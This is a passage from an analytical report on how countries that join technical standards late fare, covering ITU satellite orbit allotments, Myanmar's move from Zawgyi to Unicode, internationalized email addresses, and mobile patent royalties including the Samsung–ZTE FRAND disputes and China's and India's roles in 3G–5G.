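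India's loss in IPv4 therefore looks costly but reversible. The unequal shares of addresses have persisted since IPv6 was introduced and may never even out, but operators can evidently afford to work around them, and doing so is getting cheaper. The same shortage may last much longer for a small African operator that depends on a weak registry and has little money to run both protocols at once.

### One satellite position for every country

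The ITU's procedure for the geostationary orbit gave priority to whoever filed first. A government published its plans, dealt with any interference to satellites that others had already filed, and had the result entered in an international register. Later applicants had to design around the registered system. Staple (1986), in *The New World Satellite Order*, dates compulsory coordination to 1963 and advance publication of plans to 1971. The ITU had little power to enforce either requirement. According to ITU records, the United States brought two Satellite Business Systems satellites into use before publishing their details, though American officials questioned the records' accuracy.

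Developing countries took up the issue well before most of them could launch anything. A conference in 1971 resolved that all countries had "equal rights" to the frequencies and the orbit, according to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*. But an equal right to apply was little use to a country that might find no gaps left when it was ready. At the 1979 World Administrative Radio Conference, the first in twenty years to revise the radio rules as a whole, developing countries pressed for guaranteed future access. According to ITU (1980), this demand led to the decision, adopted as Resolution 3, to hold another conference to plan the use of the orbit.

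There were reasonable arguments against planning. Britain pointed out in 1985 that only India, France and Mexico had acknowledged difficulty in fitting new satellites around existing ones in an ITU survey the year before. According to Staple, most of India's difficulty came from the rules of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation it belonged to, which were stricter than the ITU's. Engineers were also finding ways to place satellites closer together. American satellites had needed to be 3 or 4 degrees apart in the 1970s, but 2 degrees was becoming enough. Reducing the spacing from 4 degrees to 2 increases the number of places around the full circle from 90 to 180 in each frequency band. Reserving a position for use in 2010 would also waste it until then.

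Open satellite positions were filling quickly. About two weeks before the 1985 conference opened, the American regulator assigned roughly 25 domestic positions to 11 companies. A country that waited until it could afford a satellite could not be sure that better engineering would make room as fast as demand grew.

The conference met in two sessions, and 112 countries attended the first, in 1985, according to ITU's *WARC ORB-85*. Many developing countries wanted planning to cover a wide range of frequencies. The Soviet Union had supported them in advance, but it had many satellites of its own, and halfway through it proposed limiting the plan to frequencies that few satellites were using yet. The eventual compromise adopted this limit. Countries would share out in advance the "expansion bands", 800 megahertz that the 1979 conference had allocated to satellite links between fixed points on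 the ground. In the older bands, which commercial satellites used heavily, countries got only a better procedure for settling conflicts, according to Smith's *The Space Warc Concludes* (1989).

The second session, in 1988, drew up the plan. Each ITU member received one orbital position, which could shift within a set range, and 800 megahertz of bandwidth for a satellite covering its own territory. Neighbouring countries could run a shared system. The plan also protected existing systems, a category that included any system whose details had reached the ITU before the first session opened on 8 August 1985. It took effect in March 1990 and was to last at least 20 years, according to *ORB-88 adopts plans and regulatory provisions for geostationary satellites* (1988).

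A country that joins the ITU later can still get an allotment, and its request goes ahead of other applications that the ITU has not yet examined, according to ITU's *The Fixed-Satellite Service Plan (Appendix 30B)* (2020). The newcomer may have to accept more interference than the plan normally allows, but the rule directly protects countries that join late. Internet addressing has never had a comparable protection.

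### What the reserved positions were worth

Before using its allotment, a country has to convert it into an assignment with an exact position and frequencies. By May 2023, 33 years after the plan took effect, only Bulgaria, France, Israel and Romania had done so in the lower-frequency part of the plan (ITU, 2023), and none of them is a low-income country.

A country gets its allotment for free but has to pay for the satellite, and a small country has little use for a whole satellite that serves only its own territory when it can rent part of somebody else's. The restriction to national territory also makes an allotment hard to lease out, because a commercial operator normally wants to sell to a whole region. A government can keep its allotment and apply for a second system with wider coverage, but then it has to negotiate with everyone that system might affect, much as it would without a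 plan.

An allotment that nobody uses can also lose its protection. If another country proposes a satellite that might interfere with it, the holder has four months to comment. If the holder says nothing, the other country can ask the ITU to send a reminder, and a holder that still hasn't replied 30 days later is treated as having agreed. In 2023 most allotments in the lower-frequency bands were still in fairly good condition, but Barbados had lost its protection by not answering. The plan aims for a signal at least 126 times as strong as the interference (21 decibels). At Barbados's worst-affected point, the interference would have been more than twice as strong as the signal. The Maldives, Sri Lanka and Mongolia had also lost some protection by not answering.

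The damage was much worse in a separate plan for broadcasting satellites, which transmit television directly to homes. A conference in 2000 had reworked this plan for Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. Other satellites then entered the plan, again with the help of implicit agreement, and interfered with the national positions. In 2000 Uganda's protection from interference was at least 3.6 decibels above the minimum it needed. By May 2023 it was about 22 decibels below that minimum, or roughly 150 times the interference the plan had allowed for. Belgium's protection deteriorated almost as badly, so wealth alone did not protect a country. Britain's and Germany's hardly changed.

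In 2019 the ITU's members agreed to open parts of the orbit that earlier rules had restricted, and to give countries with badly degraded positions and no other broadcasting satellites on file a special chance to choose new ones. Applications were open only from 23 March to 21 May 2020, according to Pham Viet's *Implementation of Resolution 559 (WRC-19)* (2022). Of 55 eligible countries, 45 applied, 31 of them African, and by April 2023 the ITU had entered new positions for 41. These included South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and had never had a place in the plan. Uganda's new position is at worst about 5 decibels short of full protection, a large improvement on 22, though not quite as good as what it had in 2000.

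The same conference made it easier for countries to use their allotments in the 1988 plan for designs that went beyond the original specification, as long as those designs served only their own territory. The reserve has survived, and its members have repaired it more than once, but it has been disappointing as a source of satellites. It is probably better seen as insurance, which cost poor countries little but partly lapsed if they stopped monitoring foreign filings. Uganda was a full member of the ITU the whole time its position deteriorated, so late admission can't explain the loss. A ministry with one or two people to watch for these filings can easily miss a four-month deadline.

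### Why the orbit had a reserve and the address space did not

Every member state has a vote in the ITU, and by the 1970s most members were developing countries, so they could put satellite positions on the agenda and keep them there. Internet addressing had no equivalent forum. The IETF gives governments no formal standing, and the early registries dealt with networks one at a time, so a group of developing countries had no obvious body to petition.

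Votes alone would not have been enough, because a country could enter a reservation to an ITU agreement or decline to ratify it. The large satellite powers had to consent, and they had some reason to, because they wanted other governments to respect their filings and avoid interfering with their satellites. This fits Krasner's view that outcomes follow bargaining power, since the developing countries' votes and their ability to withhold cooperation were both visible before the result. The same view helps explain how little the developing countries won. The established operators kept the bands they were using and gave up some of their freedom in bands they had hardly begun to use.

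This made timing important, as well as bargaining power. In 1979 there were 800 megahertz of new frequencies to share out, and the campaign was already under way. The unequal distribution of addresses became a prominent complaint only around twenty years ago, when American organisations already held an enormous stock. Giving everyone a fair share would have meant taking addresses away from networks that were using them. The IETF's IPv6 also seemed to make a reserve unnecessary, because it would give everybody as many addresses as they could want. The IETF did not foresee how slowly people would adopt it.

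The designers of IPv4 set aside a reserve of about 268 million addresses for "Future Use", which would have covered more than 40 per cent of India's shortfall. Nobody has found a workable way to release them. So much equipment and software cannot handle these addresses that engineers would first have to change a large part of the installed base. Proposals to do so around 2008 lapsed because the effort seemed better spent on IPv6. For a reserve to be usable later, the equipment people buy in the meantime has to support it, and somebody has to check that it does.

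Low-orbit satellites are a new test of how much latecomers can gain from having a vote in the ITU. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up moves quickly across the sky, so an operator such as SpaceX, which runs Starlink, needs hundreds or thousands of them to provide a continuous service. The 1988 plan covers only geostationary satellites. Operators of low-orbit networks file through a national government, and in many bands an earlier filing has priority over a later one, much as in the geostationary orbit before the plan. Since 2019 they have had to launch their satellites in stages or give up part of what they filed for, which discourages hoarding but reserves nothing for latecomers. ITU reported in 2025 that it was preparing a handbook of good practice on the sustainable use of these orbits.

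Developing countries have as many votes as they had in 1979, but a low-orbit network has no fixed positions to allot one per country. They have other leverage, because a foreign operator generally needs a government's permission to sell its service in that country. The government can attach conditions while the operator still wants the market.

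## Text encoding in Myanmar and the cost of moving to the common standard

Unlike IPv4, Unicode has never been short of numbers. It has room for about 1.1 million characters, so a script can be added late without displacing another. Unicode added the Myanmar script in 1999, and by 2008 its encoding worked well for Burmese, the national language. Yet in 2018 more than 90 per cent of Myanmar's phones still used a home-made rival encoding called Zawgyi, according to *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018), a post by a Facebook product manager.

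### How two encodings garble each other's text

A character encoding is a table, like Unicode's, that links the numbers in a text file to letters. If two people use different tables, each person's text appears scrambled on the other's screen. Mg Sun (2016), in *Migration(s)&Challenges*, illustrated this with an imaginary font that shows A as B, B as C and C as A, so "ABOUT TO CHANGE" appears as "BCOUT TO AHBNGE".

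Zawgyi and Unicode use the same range of numbers for Burmese, but the same number can stand for different characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Myanmar* explains that no font can display both correctly, because the numbers alone don't show which encoding the writer was using.

Unicode and Zawgyi also divide Burmese script into different units. A Burmese syllable is a consonant with signs above, below or around it, and the signs change shape to make room for one another. Unicode has one number for each sign, and the software that displays the text chooses the shape. Zawgyi has separate numbers for different shapes of the same sign, and the typist has to pick the one that fits. The *ra* sign, which wraps around a consonant, has as many as eight. Hotchkiss, in *Battle of the fonts*, counts six ways to store the word *myo* in Zawgyi that all look right to a reader but that a computer treats as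 different words.

### First a faulty table, then missing software

Experts from Myanmar commented on the draft table at a meeting in London in September 1998, after other countries had already voted on it. They got the script's name changed from "Burmese" to "Myanmar", according to ISO/IEC JTC1/SC2/WG2's *Disposition of Comments Report on SC 2 N 3106* (1998).

They were less successful with the medials, the small forms that *ya*, *ra*, *wa* and *ha* take when they follow another consonant. The draft had no numbers for these and relied on a control character, much like the *coeng* design that Cambodia later opposed. The Myanmar delegation agreed to test this, as long as the table kept room for the medials in case the tests went badly.

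ISO/IEC JTC1/SC2/WG2's *Proposal to encode seven additional Myanmar characters in the UCS* (2006) reports that developers and officials met in Yangon in February 2006 and agreed that the existing Unicode design for Myanmar script "does not work adequately". The word for "to refuse", for instance, came out with its letters in the wrong places. The Irish and British standards bodies and three Myanmar organisations asked for seven new characters, including the four medial consonants. They wanted them quickly, because all the Unicode software inside Myanmar was still experimental and any delay would create text that would need converting.

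Unicode released the new characters in April 2008. Myanmar had won part of what Cambodia failed to win in 2001, and an American humanities grant had helped pay for the work. Hosken writes in *Representing Myanmar in Unicode* that the change would have been nearly impossible if many people had already been using the old design, and that Unicode will make no more changes for Burmese. A large extension in 2009 added characters for minority languages, and the table now covers about 30 languages besides Burmese.

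Early versions of Windows could not fit together the signs of a syllable in Myanmar script, so the font designer Ngwe Tun gave each shape its own number in a font called Myazedi, which cost $100 per user. Zawgyi, a free font released in 2006, resembled Myazedi so closely that its first version still contained some of Ngwe Tun's copyright messages.

Zawgyi's developer, Ye Myat Thu, defended it in Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* by saying that Unicode could not handle the four medials at the time. This was true, but the 2006 proposal lists a Ye Myat Thu from a Mandalay company among the people consulted, so he may well have known that a fix was coming.

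Demand for news in Burmese jumped with the monks' protests of September 2007 and the cyclone of May 2008. A popular news portal used Zawgyi and offered the font as a download, and bloggers then adopted it. A better Unicode font arrived in December 2007, but the linguist Justin Watkins (2016) describes it as "too late!" in *Why we should stop Zawgyi in its tracks*.

Software companies then took years to catch up with the corrected table. In January 2009, Ngwe Tun told the developers of a text-drawing library that their code still followed the old design, in *HarfBuzz Implementation about Myanmar Script, Burmese Language for Unicode 5.1*. Full support came to Windows and Macs only in about 2011, according to Global Voices' *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi* (2019). Android phones had a Unicode font from 2013, but no Burmese keyboard. Western sanctions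 were one reason for the delay. Microsoft and Apple had helped other countries standardise years earlier, but Myanmar missed out, according to Inquirer Technology's *Code War* (2019).

The price of SIM cards fell steeply in 2013 and 2014, and smartphone use rose rapidly. Phone shops installed Zawgyi for their customers, and Samsung and Huawei, the two most popular brands, began to sell phones with Zawgyi preinstalled.

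### What people lost in the meantime

The most obvious problem was search. Someone who typed *myo* one way would not find it where a writer had stored it in any of the other five ways. Government databases had the same problem. Burmese Wikipedia, whose editors write in Unicode, was illegible on most of the country's phones.

Zawgyi hurt speakers of minority languages more than Burmese speakers, who could at least write to one another. Its extra shapes occupied code points that Unicode had reserved for languages such as Shan and Mon, so a phone set up for Zawgyi couldn't handle those languages at all.

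The most serious charge concerns hate speech. In August 2018, after ethnic violence in Myanmar, Su admitted that Facebook had been "too slow" to act against hate and misinformation there. Phones using Zawgyi garbled Facebook's help pages and reporting tools, and few people reported abusive posts. Abuse is also harder to detect with software when each word has several spellings.

Facebook's problems with moderating Burmese posts also had causes other than the encoding. In late 2018 it had 99 Burmese-language reviewers for about 20 million users in Myanmar, or one for every 202,000. The global average was one for every 115,000, according to the campaigner Victoire Rio, interviewed by Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon in *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*. Between the end of 2017 and the second quarter of 2018, the share of removed hate speech that Facebook had found for itself rose from 13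 to 52 per cent. Nearly every phone still used Zawgyi then, so most of that improvement must have come from Facebook spending more on staff and detection. Mistakes also continued after the switch to Unicode. In April 2021 Facebook removed as hate speech a Burmese post about cutting off the military's funds, and the Oversight Board, which reviews such decisions, overturned the removal.

### How the country switched

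Campaigners had tried to get people to switch to the common standard voluntarily, without much success. According to Mg Sun, the 2015 attempt raised the number of users "from a few hundreds to a few thousands". Anybody who switched alone could no longer read messages from friends, which discouraged people from switching first. Farrell and Saloner described this problem as excess inertia.

Government departments had moved to Unicode by April 2019, and the government finally required telecoms companies, banks and the media to use it from 1 October. The information ministry's email telling Frontier Myanmar to switch was still in Zawgyi.

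Automatic conversion made the change bearable. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* describes how the company built it into its apps that September. A statistical model, trained on posts whose encoding Facebook already knew, estimates whether the writer was using Zawgyi or Unicode. The app works out which one the reader's phone uses by measuring the width of a test string. Certain pairs of character codes merge into one character in one encoding but appear side by side in the other, so the string's width depends on the encoding. If the writer's and reader's encodings differ, Facebook's server converts the text before the phone displays it.

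The model was least accurate on short messages because they contain little text to analyze, but it was still much better than detectors that used hand-written rules. Those tended to mistake Shan and Mon for Zawgyi, and converting it would have scrambled text that was already correct. Google had published its detection and conversion software for anyone to use, and Facebook based its own system on it.

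People who switched to Unicode could now still read their friends' Zawgyi posts on Facebook, and their friends could read theirs. This removed most of the disadvantage of switching early, at least on a site that many people in Myanmar treated as the whole internet. In other apps, and in texts from banks and phone companies, people still saw gibberish if their phones used a different encoding from the text.

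Google and Facebook paid for the converters, and ministries, phone companies and publishers paid to change their own systems. Volunteers updated strangers' phones in teashops. Users bore the rest of the cost, and the poorest had the most trouble. An estimated 10 to 15 per cent of phones, mainly older ones, could not switch to Unicode. If each of the country's roughly 20 million internet users had one phone, two to three million people would have needed a new one.

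There seems to be no recent count of Zawgyi users, so it is hard to tell how complete the switch to Unicode is. Facebook said in 2019 that it would keep converting text until most people in Myanmar used Unicode. It turned conversion off in mid-2025, according to a petition update by Saw Aung Myin (2025). This suggests that only a minority still use Zawgyi, but the evidence is weak. Ye Myat Thu asked in 2019 what would happen to years of Zawgyi posts. Any that Facebook still stores in Zawgyi are presumably now unreadable on a Unicode phone.

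### Late into the standard or late into the products

Myanmar was late to join the work on its own script, and then late to get working software. The faulty 1999 table gave font designers a good reason to depart from the standard. It probably also delayed the big software companies, since there was little point in building on a design that was about to change.

The late software did more damage than the errors in Unicode's table of Myanmar characters. Even a perfect table would have been useless in 1999 because ordinary computers couldn't display the script. The table was correct by April 2008, before most of Zawgyi's eventual users had bought a phone. If their phones had come with a Unicode font and a Burmese keyboard, most of them would probably never have needed Zawgyi.

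Cambodia's experience supports the same conclusion. It lost the argument over its Unicode table, but according to a Burmese developer whom Hotchkiss quotes, its government then required companies to use Unicode if they wanted to sell in the country, and that settled the choice of encoding. Myanmar got a better deal from the standards body but had a much worse decade. One developer's account of another country isn't strong evidence, but it fits the timing in Myanmar.

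The faulty table was therefore a temporary disadvantage, although correcting it took almost ten years from the London meeting. The spread of Zawgyi was costly but reversible. Myanmar was still poor when it moved away from Zawgyi, but its government was willing to set a deadline and two of the world's richest companies were willing to write the converters.

### Domain names in other scripts

Domain names could originally contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens. When the IETF admitted other scripts in 2003, it kept this system and added a converter that turns a name in another script into a Latin string before software looks it up. The Hindi word for "test" becomes "xn--11b5bs1di", in an example from *Universal Acceptance Readiness Evaluations* by ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide. The first top-level domains (the last part of a name, such as "org") in other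 scripts opened in 2010, and by April 2026 there were 151, in 37 languages, according to ICANN's *Internationalized Domain Names in Action Globally* (2026).

All the major browsers now handle these names, but support for email addresses is much worse. Addresses were limited to unaccented Latin characters until 2010, as Levine notes, and most websites still treat them that way. *Celebrating 10 Years of the Universal Acceptance Steering Group* (UASG, 2025) reports a volunteer group's repeated tests of 1,000 websites. The share that accepted an address written entirely in a local language rose from 8 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it would take about a century to reach the 90 per cent that already accept the longer new Latin endings.

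One cause was a second standard, HTML, the language of web pages. In 2019 UASG found that the biggest obstacle was HTML's ready-made email box, which rejected these addresses. Many websites use that box, so their developers may never have known they were turning anyone away.

Mail servers are improving somewhat faster. The share of domains whose servers can handle such addresses rose from 19.5 per cent in 2021 to 29.2 per cent in 2026, according to CircleID's *ICANN Sets Guidelines to Advance Universal Acceptance of Internationalized Domains and Email* (2026), although the number of servers tested fell over the same period.

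Each website could fix the problem with little work, usually by updating the code that checks addresses. But few people have a Khmer or Hindi email address, so a website loses little by rejecting such addresses, and people have little reason to get an address that most websites reject. A large country can address this within its own market. Chinese browsers and search engines, for example, all support Chinese domain names. Cambodia could require the same of Cambodian software, but it can't make a foreign airline or bank rewrite its sign-up page.

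For domain names in browsers, late inclusion was a costly but reversible disadvantage. For email addresses, a small country's disadvantage so far meets the test of permanence. It has outlasted both the admission of other scripts and a revision of the rules, and the country can't pay to remove it because other people own the software. The loss is fairly mild for anyone who can use a Latin address, and nothing in the design makes it last, whereas the rule against moving characters makes Khmer's disadvantage last.

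## Mobile telephony: patent royalties, and entry when a new generation begins

A phone bought in Nairobi also works in Oslo because the networks in both cities follow specifications from 3GPP, the partnership through which companies write mobile standards. Few Kenyans helped write those specifications. Mobile phones mostly worked from the start in late-joining countries, so these countries avoided the trouble Myanmar had with text. But the companies that designed the technology hold patents on it and collect royalties on phones sold worldwide.

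Mobile telephony also starts over with a new generation of standards about every ten years. The first 2G networks opened in the early 1990s, 3G in 2001, 4G around 2010 and 5G around 2019. If Arthur's model is right, each new generation should give latecomers another chance.

### How an invention becomes an essential patent

Suppose an engineer works out how a phone can send data using less battery power. Her company applies for a patent and proposes the method to a 3GPP working group. If the group puts it into the specification, every phone maker that follows the specification uses the invention and needs a licence. ETSI (2022), the European partner in 3GPP, defines a patent as essential if it is technically impossible to comply with the standard without infringing it. A patent is not essential if there is another way to comply, however expensive.

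A company that proposes a feature must tell ETSI about any of its patents that the feature might make essential. ETSI then asks the company to promise in writing, within three months, to license the patent on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The company can't withdraw this promise, which also binds anyone who later buys the patent. But the company may require licensees to license their own essential patents in return.

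If a patent owner refuses to license its patent and the standard hasn't been published yet, ETSI looks for a different technology, and stops work on the standard if there isn't one. After publication, ETSI's members can still vote to redesign the standard around the patent, but they have to consider what companies have already invested. Users of a standard therefore have the most bargaining power before publication, when late-joining countries are mostly absent. The FRAND promise does protect latecomers, though, because a phone maker founded next year can demand a licence just as Samsung can.

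The promise doesn't include a price, and ETSI has no tribunal to set one. In the English High Court judgment *Samsung Electronics Co, Ltd v ZTE Corporation*, Meade (2026) repeats another judge's view that this gap makes the whole system "dysfunctional".

ETSI also does not check whether the patents that companies declare are really essential, as ETSI (2025) acknowledges. Companies have good reasons to declare too many. They often have to decide before the specification is final, and courts have restricted the enforcement of patents declared late. PA Consulting's *5G Standard Essential Patents Transparency* (2025) counts 137,446 declared patent families. A family is the set of patents and applications that cover one invention in different countries. In the firm's reviews, fewer than half of the patents declared for any mobile generation have turned out to be essential.

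### What Samsung owes ZTE

LexisNexis' *Who Is Leading the 5G Patent Race?* (2026) describes the two main ways courts work out a FRAND royalty. They can start from the price in a similar licence and adjust it, or work from the top down, estimating what all the essential patents in a phone are worth together and giving each owner a share.

Samsung and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE failed to agree on renewing their 2021 patent licence. Each uses the other's patents, but Samsung sells far more phones, so both accepted that Samsung would pay ZTE. In spring 2026, courts in London, Munich and Chongqing gave their views on the price.

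The Munich court worked from the top down. It assumed that royalties on all the cellular patents in a device come to 8 per cent of its price, that Samsung's phones and tablets sell for $170 on average, and that ZTE owns 5.7 per cent of the relevant patents:

- All cellular patents: 8% × $170 = $13.60 a device
- ZTE's patents: 5.7% × $13.60 = about $0.78 a device

Over five years this came to about $1.1 billion, which implies roughly 1.4 billion devices. The court took off 30 per cent because Samsung buys in bulk and added 10 per cent for Samsung's conduct in the negotiations, which left about $860 million. It then subtracted $134 million for ZTE's use of Samsung's patents, which gave $726 million, and allowed 10 per cent leeway, which set an upper limit of about $799 million. ZTE had offered a six-year licence for $731 million. *Continued FRAND Divergence* (Al-Marzoog, Reiser and colleagues,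 2026) reports that the court held this offer to be within the FRAND range and granted ZTE an injunction against Samsung in Germany.

The inputs to this calculation are weak. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) points out that the court cited no evidence for the 8 per cent total burden. Samsung's actual prices are above $170, according to ip fray's *Munich I Regional Court judgment says ZTE could have demanded up to $798.6M* (2026). If the total burden were 3.4 per cent, ZTE's share would fall from 78 cents a device to 33.

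Meade started from a licence that ZTE had given Apple in 2020 and arrived at $392 million for five years. The Munich court indicated that it would have chosen $640 million for the same period, or 63 per cent more, and the Chongqing court accepted ZTE's $731 million for six years. The gap was much wider in a dispute over 4G patents between Apple and the patent owner Optis, where an English trial judge set the fee at $56.43 million and the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million. The UK Supreme Court set aside both figures on 2 December 2026 (McDermott, *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple*, 2026). A new judge will start again, partly because the trial judge had used a method of his own that the parties learned of only from his draft judgment (Inquisitr, *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee*, 2026). Unlike Apple and Samsung, a phone maker in Dhaka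 probably can't afford to litigate the price of a licence.

The case also shows how a late start in licensing can have lasting effects. Meade found that ZTE had hardly any experience of selling licences when it negotiated with Samsung and Apple, and that American sanctions had left it needing cash quickly. It was "materially outmatched" and got a low price from both. If courts use those first licences as a guide to later ones, the low price carries over. The Munich court refused to consider them for this reason, while Meade used the Apple licence but adjusted the price upwards. A company can get such a correction only if it can pay for a trial.

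### What a $100 phone pays

If royalties total 8 per cent of a phone's price, the maker of a $100 phone would owe $8, of which ZTE would get about 46 cents. But patent owners can also charge a fixed sum per device, which is a larger share of the price of a cheap phone than of an expensive one.

There is good evidence that actual royalties are lower than the Munich court assumed. In *Cellular SEP Royalties and 5G*, Galetovic and colleagues (2023) found that patent owners earned $14.2 billion from the 1.42 billion smartphones sold in 2016. That is about $10 a phone, or about 3.4 per cent of the average price of $298. The percentage hardly changed between 2009 and 2016, even as smartphones replaced simpler phones. They estimate that cellular royalties averaged $9.79 a device from 2015 to 2022.

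| How the royalty is set | Owed on a $100 phone |
|---|---|
| 3.4% of the price (all patents, 2016 average) | $3.40 |
| 8% of the price (Munich court's assumption) | $8.00 |
| Fixed sum of $9.79 (average, 2015–2022) | $9.79 |
| Fixed sum of $13.60 (Munich court's figure for a $170 device) | $13.60 |

Suppose a phone sells for $100 and costs $94 to make and sell before royalties. With royalties at 3.4 per cent of the price, the maker keeps $2.60 of its $6 margin. At 8 per cent, it loses $2 on every phone.

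Galetovic and colleagues argue that royalties this low are incompatible with monopoly. In their model, a single owner of all the patents would have taken about two-thirds of what people spent on smartphones, and 21 owners each acting alone would have taken 79 per cent. These predictions depend on an assumed demand curve, so they are less convincing than the revenue figures. But the revenue figures are averages across all phones, and they leave out the value of licences that companies swap with one another.

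Royalties put a phone maker at a disadvantage when its rivals pay less. If every maker paid the same royalty, prices would rise and buyers would bear the cost. If every patent owner gave Samsung the Munich court's 30 per cent discount, Samsung would owe $5.60 on a $100 phone and a small company $8, and Samsung's own patents would reduce its bill further. A small company also has many patent owners to deal with. Patently (2025) counts more than 100 licensors of 5G patents, up from a few dozen when 5G was introduced. Some license jointly through patent pools, so a phone maker need not negotiate with each one.

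For people who just want a phone, a common standard has been worth far more than a few dollars. By 2005, GSM, the European 2G standard, had so many users that the operators' trade association got Motorola to supply phones to poor countries for under $40, and then for under $30. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and more than 40 in 2010, though some people had several. No African country had designed any part of GSM. The standard remained useful long after richer countries had moved on, and Galetovic and colleagues note that manufacturers shipped about as many GSM devices in 2020 as in 2007. Patents normally last 20 years, so the earliest GSM inventions were free to use by 2020.

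### Did royalties ruin India's phone makers?

PA Consulting finds that ten companies own 72 per cent of the declared 5G patent families with at least one granted patent. The next 30 own 26 per cent, and everyone else owns 2 per cent. These 40 companies are from China, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, Europe and Canada. None is from India, Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia.

Giné, in *Technology Standards in Developing Countries*, a World Bank presentation, blames royalties for the decline of Indian low-cost brands such as Micromax and Lava. He argues that royalties charged as a percentage of the phone's price, rather than the chip's, are hardest on makers with thin margins, and that the burden grows as each patent owner adds its own royalty. Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi could negotiate and absorb the cost, but the Indian brands couldn't make a profit once they had to pay.

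Giné gives no figures for either company, but the mechanism is plausible. Legal procedure can add to the pressure. WilmerHale reports that the Delhi High Court has again required phone makers to provide security during a patent case, so a company may have to put up money before the court decides what it owes.

Patent royalties don't explain the timing of Micromax's decline very well, though. Ericsson sued Micromax in Delhi in March 2013, and Micromax went on growing. At the end of 2014 it was competing with Samsung to be India's biggest smartphone seller. It declined after Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo arrived from China with good phones at low prices. Then in September 2016 Reliance Jio opened a 4G-only network, while the Indian brands were still selling a lot of 3G phones. They had also relied heavily on designs bought from Chinese factories, which made it hard to offer anything their new competitors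 didn't.

Xiaomi is a useful comparison because it was a young company at the time. It had sold its first phone in 2011, three years after Micromax, and had few patents to trade. Ericsson sued it too, in the same court, and won a brief ban on its sales in India in December 2014. Three years later Xiaomi was the market leader. It had more money behind it than Micromax did, so it could probably bear the same royalties more easily, but the royalties can't have been the main difference between the two.

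Transsion, a Chinese company that sells cheap phones mainly in Africa and South Asia, also suggests that a low-cost maker can survive royalties. It has now declared enough patents to be in PA Consulting's top 40. In July 2026 it settled a dispute with Ericsson with a cross-licence, in which each side licenses the other's patents (Evertiq's *Ericsson och Transsion når uppgörelse för patenttvist* (2026)), and in October it signed another with the American chip designer Qualcomm (World IP Review's *Qualcomm and Transsion sign five-year cross-licensing deal*). But Transsion was already very large by then. As Giné notes, patent owners often leave small markets alone until they grow, so a low-cost maker may not have to pay full royalties until it is big enough to be worth suing.

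Royalties therefore probably worsened the problems the Indian brands already had. Joining 3GPP at the start probably would not have prevented this, because membership would have produced patents only if Indian laboratories had been inventing radio technology in the 1990s, and few were.

### China's route from 2G to 5G

China contributed almost nothing to the design of 2G. It bought foreign equipment and used foreign standards, and its manufacturers paid foreign patent owners. It sought a larger role in 3G, and in 1998 the state-owned company Datang, working with Siemens, proposed a standard called TD-SCDMA to the ITU. In TD-SCDMA, the phone and the network took turns transmitting on the same frequency (time division), whereas most 3G systems used separate frequencies for sending and receiving. The ITU accepted TD-SCDMA in 2000 as one of several 3G standards, and 3GPP added it to its specifications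 the following year.

TD-SCDMA won acceptance much faster than it became commercially workable. The Chinese government didn't license any 3G network until January 2009, more than seven years after the first one opened in Japan, in large part because it was waiting for TD-SCDMA. It then assigned the Chinese standard to China Mobile, the country's biggest operator, and let two smaller operators use foreign ones. China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from. Apple sold no iPhone for its network until January 2014, when China Mobile was already moving to 4G. No other country built a large TD-SCDMA network, so China had no foreign customers to share the cost of the equipment and chips.

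A country with a national standard still has to pay royalties. Ernst and colleagues list technology development and licence fees for essential patents among the most expensive parts of standardisation, for new standards as well as existing ones.

Chinese companies pushed for a time-division mode within the common 4G standard, and 3GPP included one. In June 2022, China's patent office calculated that Chinese owners had declared 39.9 per cent of 5G patent families, ahead of the United States with 34.6 per cent and South Korea with 9.2 per cent (CGTN 2022). Huawei alone had 14 per cent, and LexisNexis still ranked it first in January 2026.

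China's lead is less certain if one counts only patents that are actually essential to the standard. Bird & Bird's *5G patent leadership by country* adjusted the 2020 figures for this, using evidence from the English High Court, and put European Union companies ahead. According to WilmerHale, the Munich court later thought it should have reduced the value of ZTE's patents by 15 per cent because the Chinese state had encouraged companies to file them.

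Royalties have also shifted more slowly than patent ownership. Galetovic and colleagues estimate that cellular royalties totalled about $90 billion from 2015 to 2022, of which Qualcomm received 62 per cent and Huawei under 4 per cent. Most phones in those years used 3G or 4G, so these shares partly reflect older inventions. Huawei's licensing revenue from all its patents was about $630 million in 2024, according to Xinhua's *Huawei, HP ink global patent cross-licensing pact* (2026). CSIS's *The New SEP Powerhouse* says only that China's position as a net payer of royalties "may be shifting". But Chinese companies can now trade patents with the firms they used to pay, and Huawei (2026) announced a broad cross-licence with Qualcomm in October.

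It is hard to tell how much of this China owes to TD-SCDMA. The project gave Chinese engineers practice in writing and negotiating a standard, and Datang now owns enough patents that Samsung took a licence in 2024. But Huawei owns many more patents, and it grew largely by selling equipment for the European-backed standards abroad. China might well have reached a similar position in 5G without making its largest operator use a 3G technology that other operators didn't want.

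China's late start in mobile standards was costly, but China reversed the disadvantage in about twenty years. Arthur's model fits this history fairly well, since China's influence increased from one generation to the next. But China also became much richer in that time, and it had hundreds of millions of customers and two of the world's largest equipment makers, so Krasner's theory of bargaining power fits just as well.

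### India's rival 5G standard

India is a better test because it was still a lower-middle-income country when 5G arrived and had no equipment maker comparable to Huawei. Karandikar, a former chairman of the Indian standards organisation TSDSI, writes that India had no standards organisation of this kind and took no part in the work on 2G and 3G. India set up TSDSI in 2014, and TSDSI joined 3GPP in 2015.

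Indian engineers wanted 5G to reach villages more cheaply. The government was already extending optical fibre to the offices of village councils, so an operator could put a mast at each office and serve the surrounding villages by radio. Masts with a range of 3 kilometres would reach about 60 per cent of villages, and masts with a range of 6 kilometres would reach more than 90 per cent. The ITU's draft test for rural 5G assumed a range of about 1 kilometre. A 6-kilometre cell covers about 36 times as much ground as a 1-kilometre cell.

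TSDSI's members proposed an additional test, with large cells and users who don't move fast. In 2017 the ITU made the test mandatory in its requirements for 5G. India had won its argument about what 5G should be able to do, but companies in 3GPP would decide how 5G would do it.
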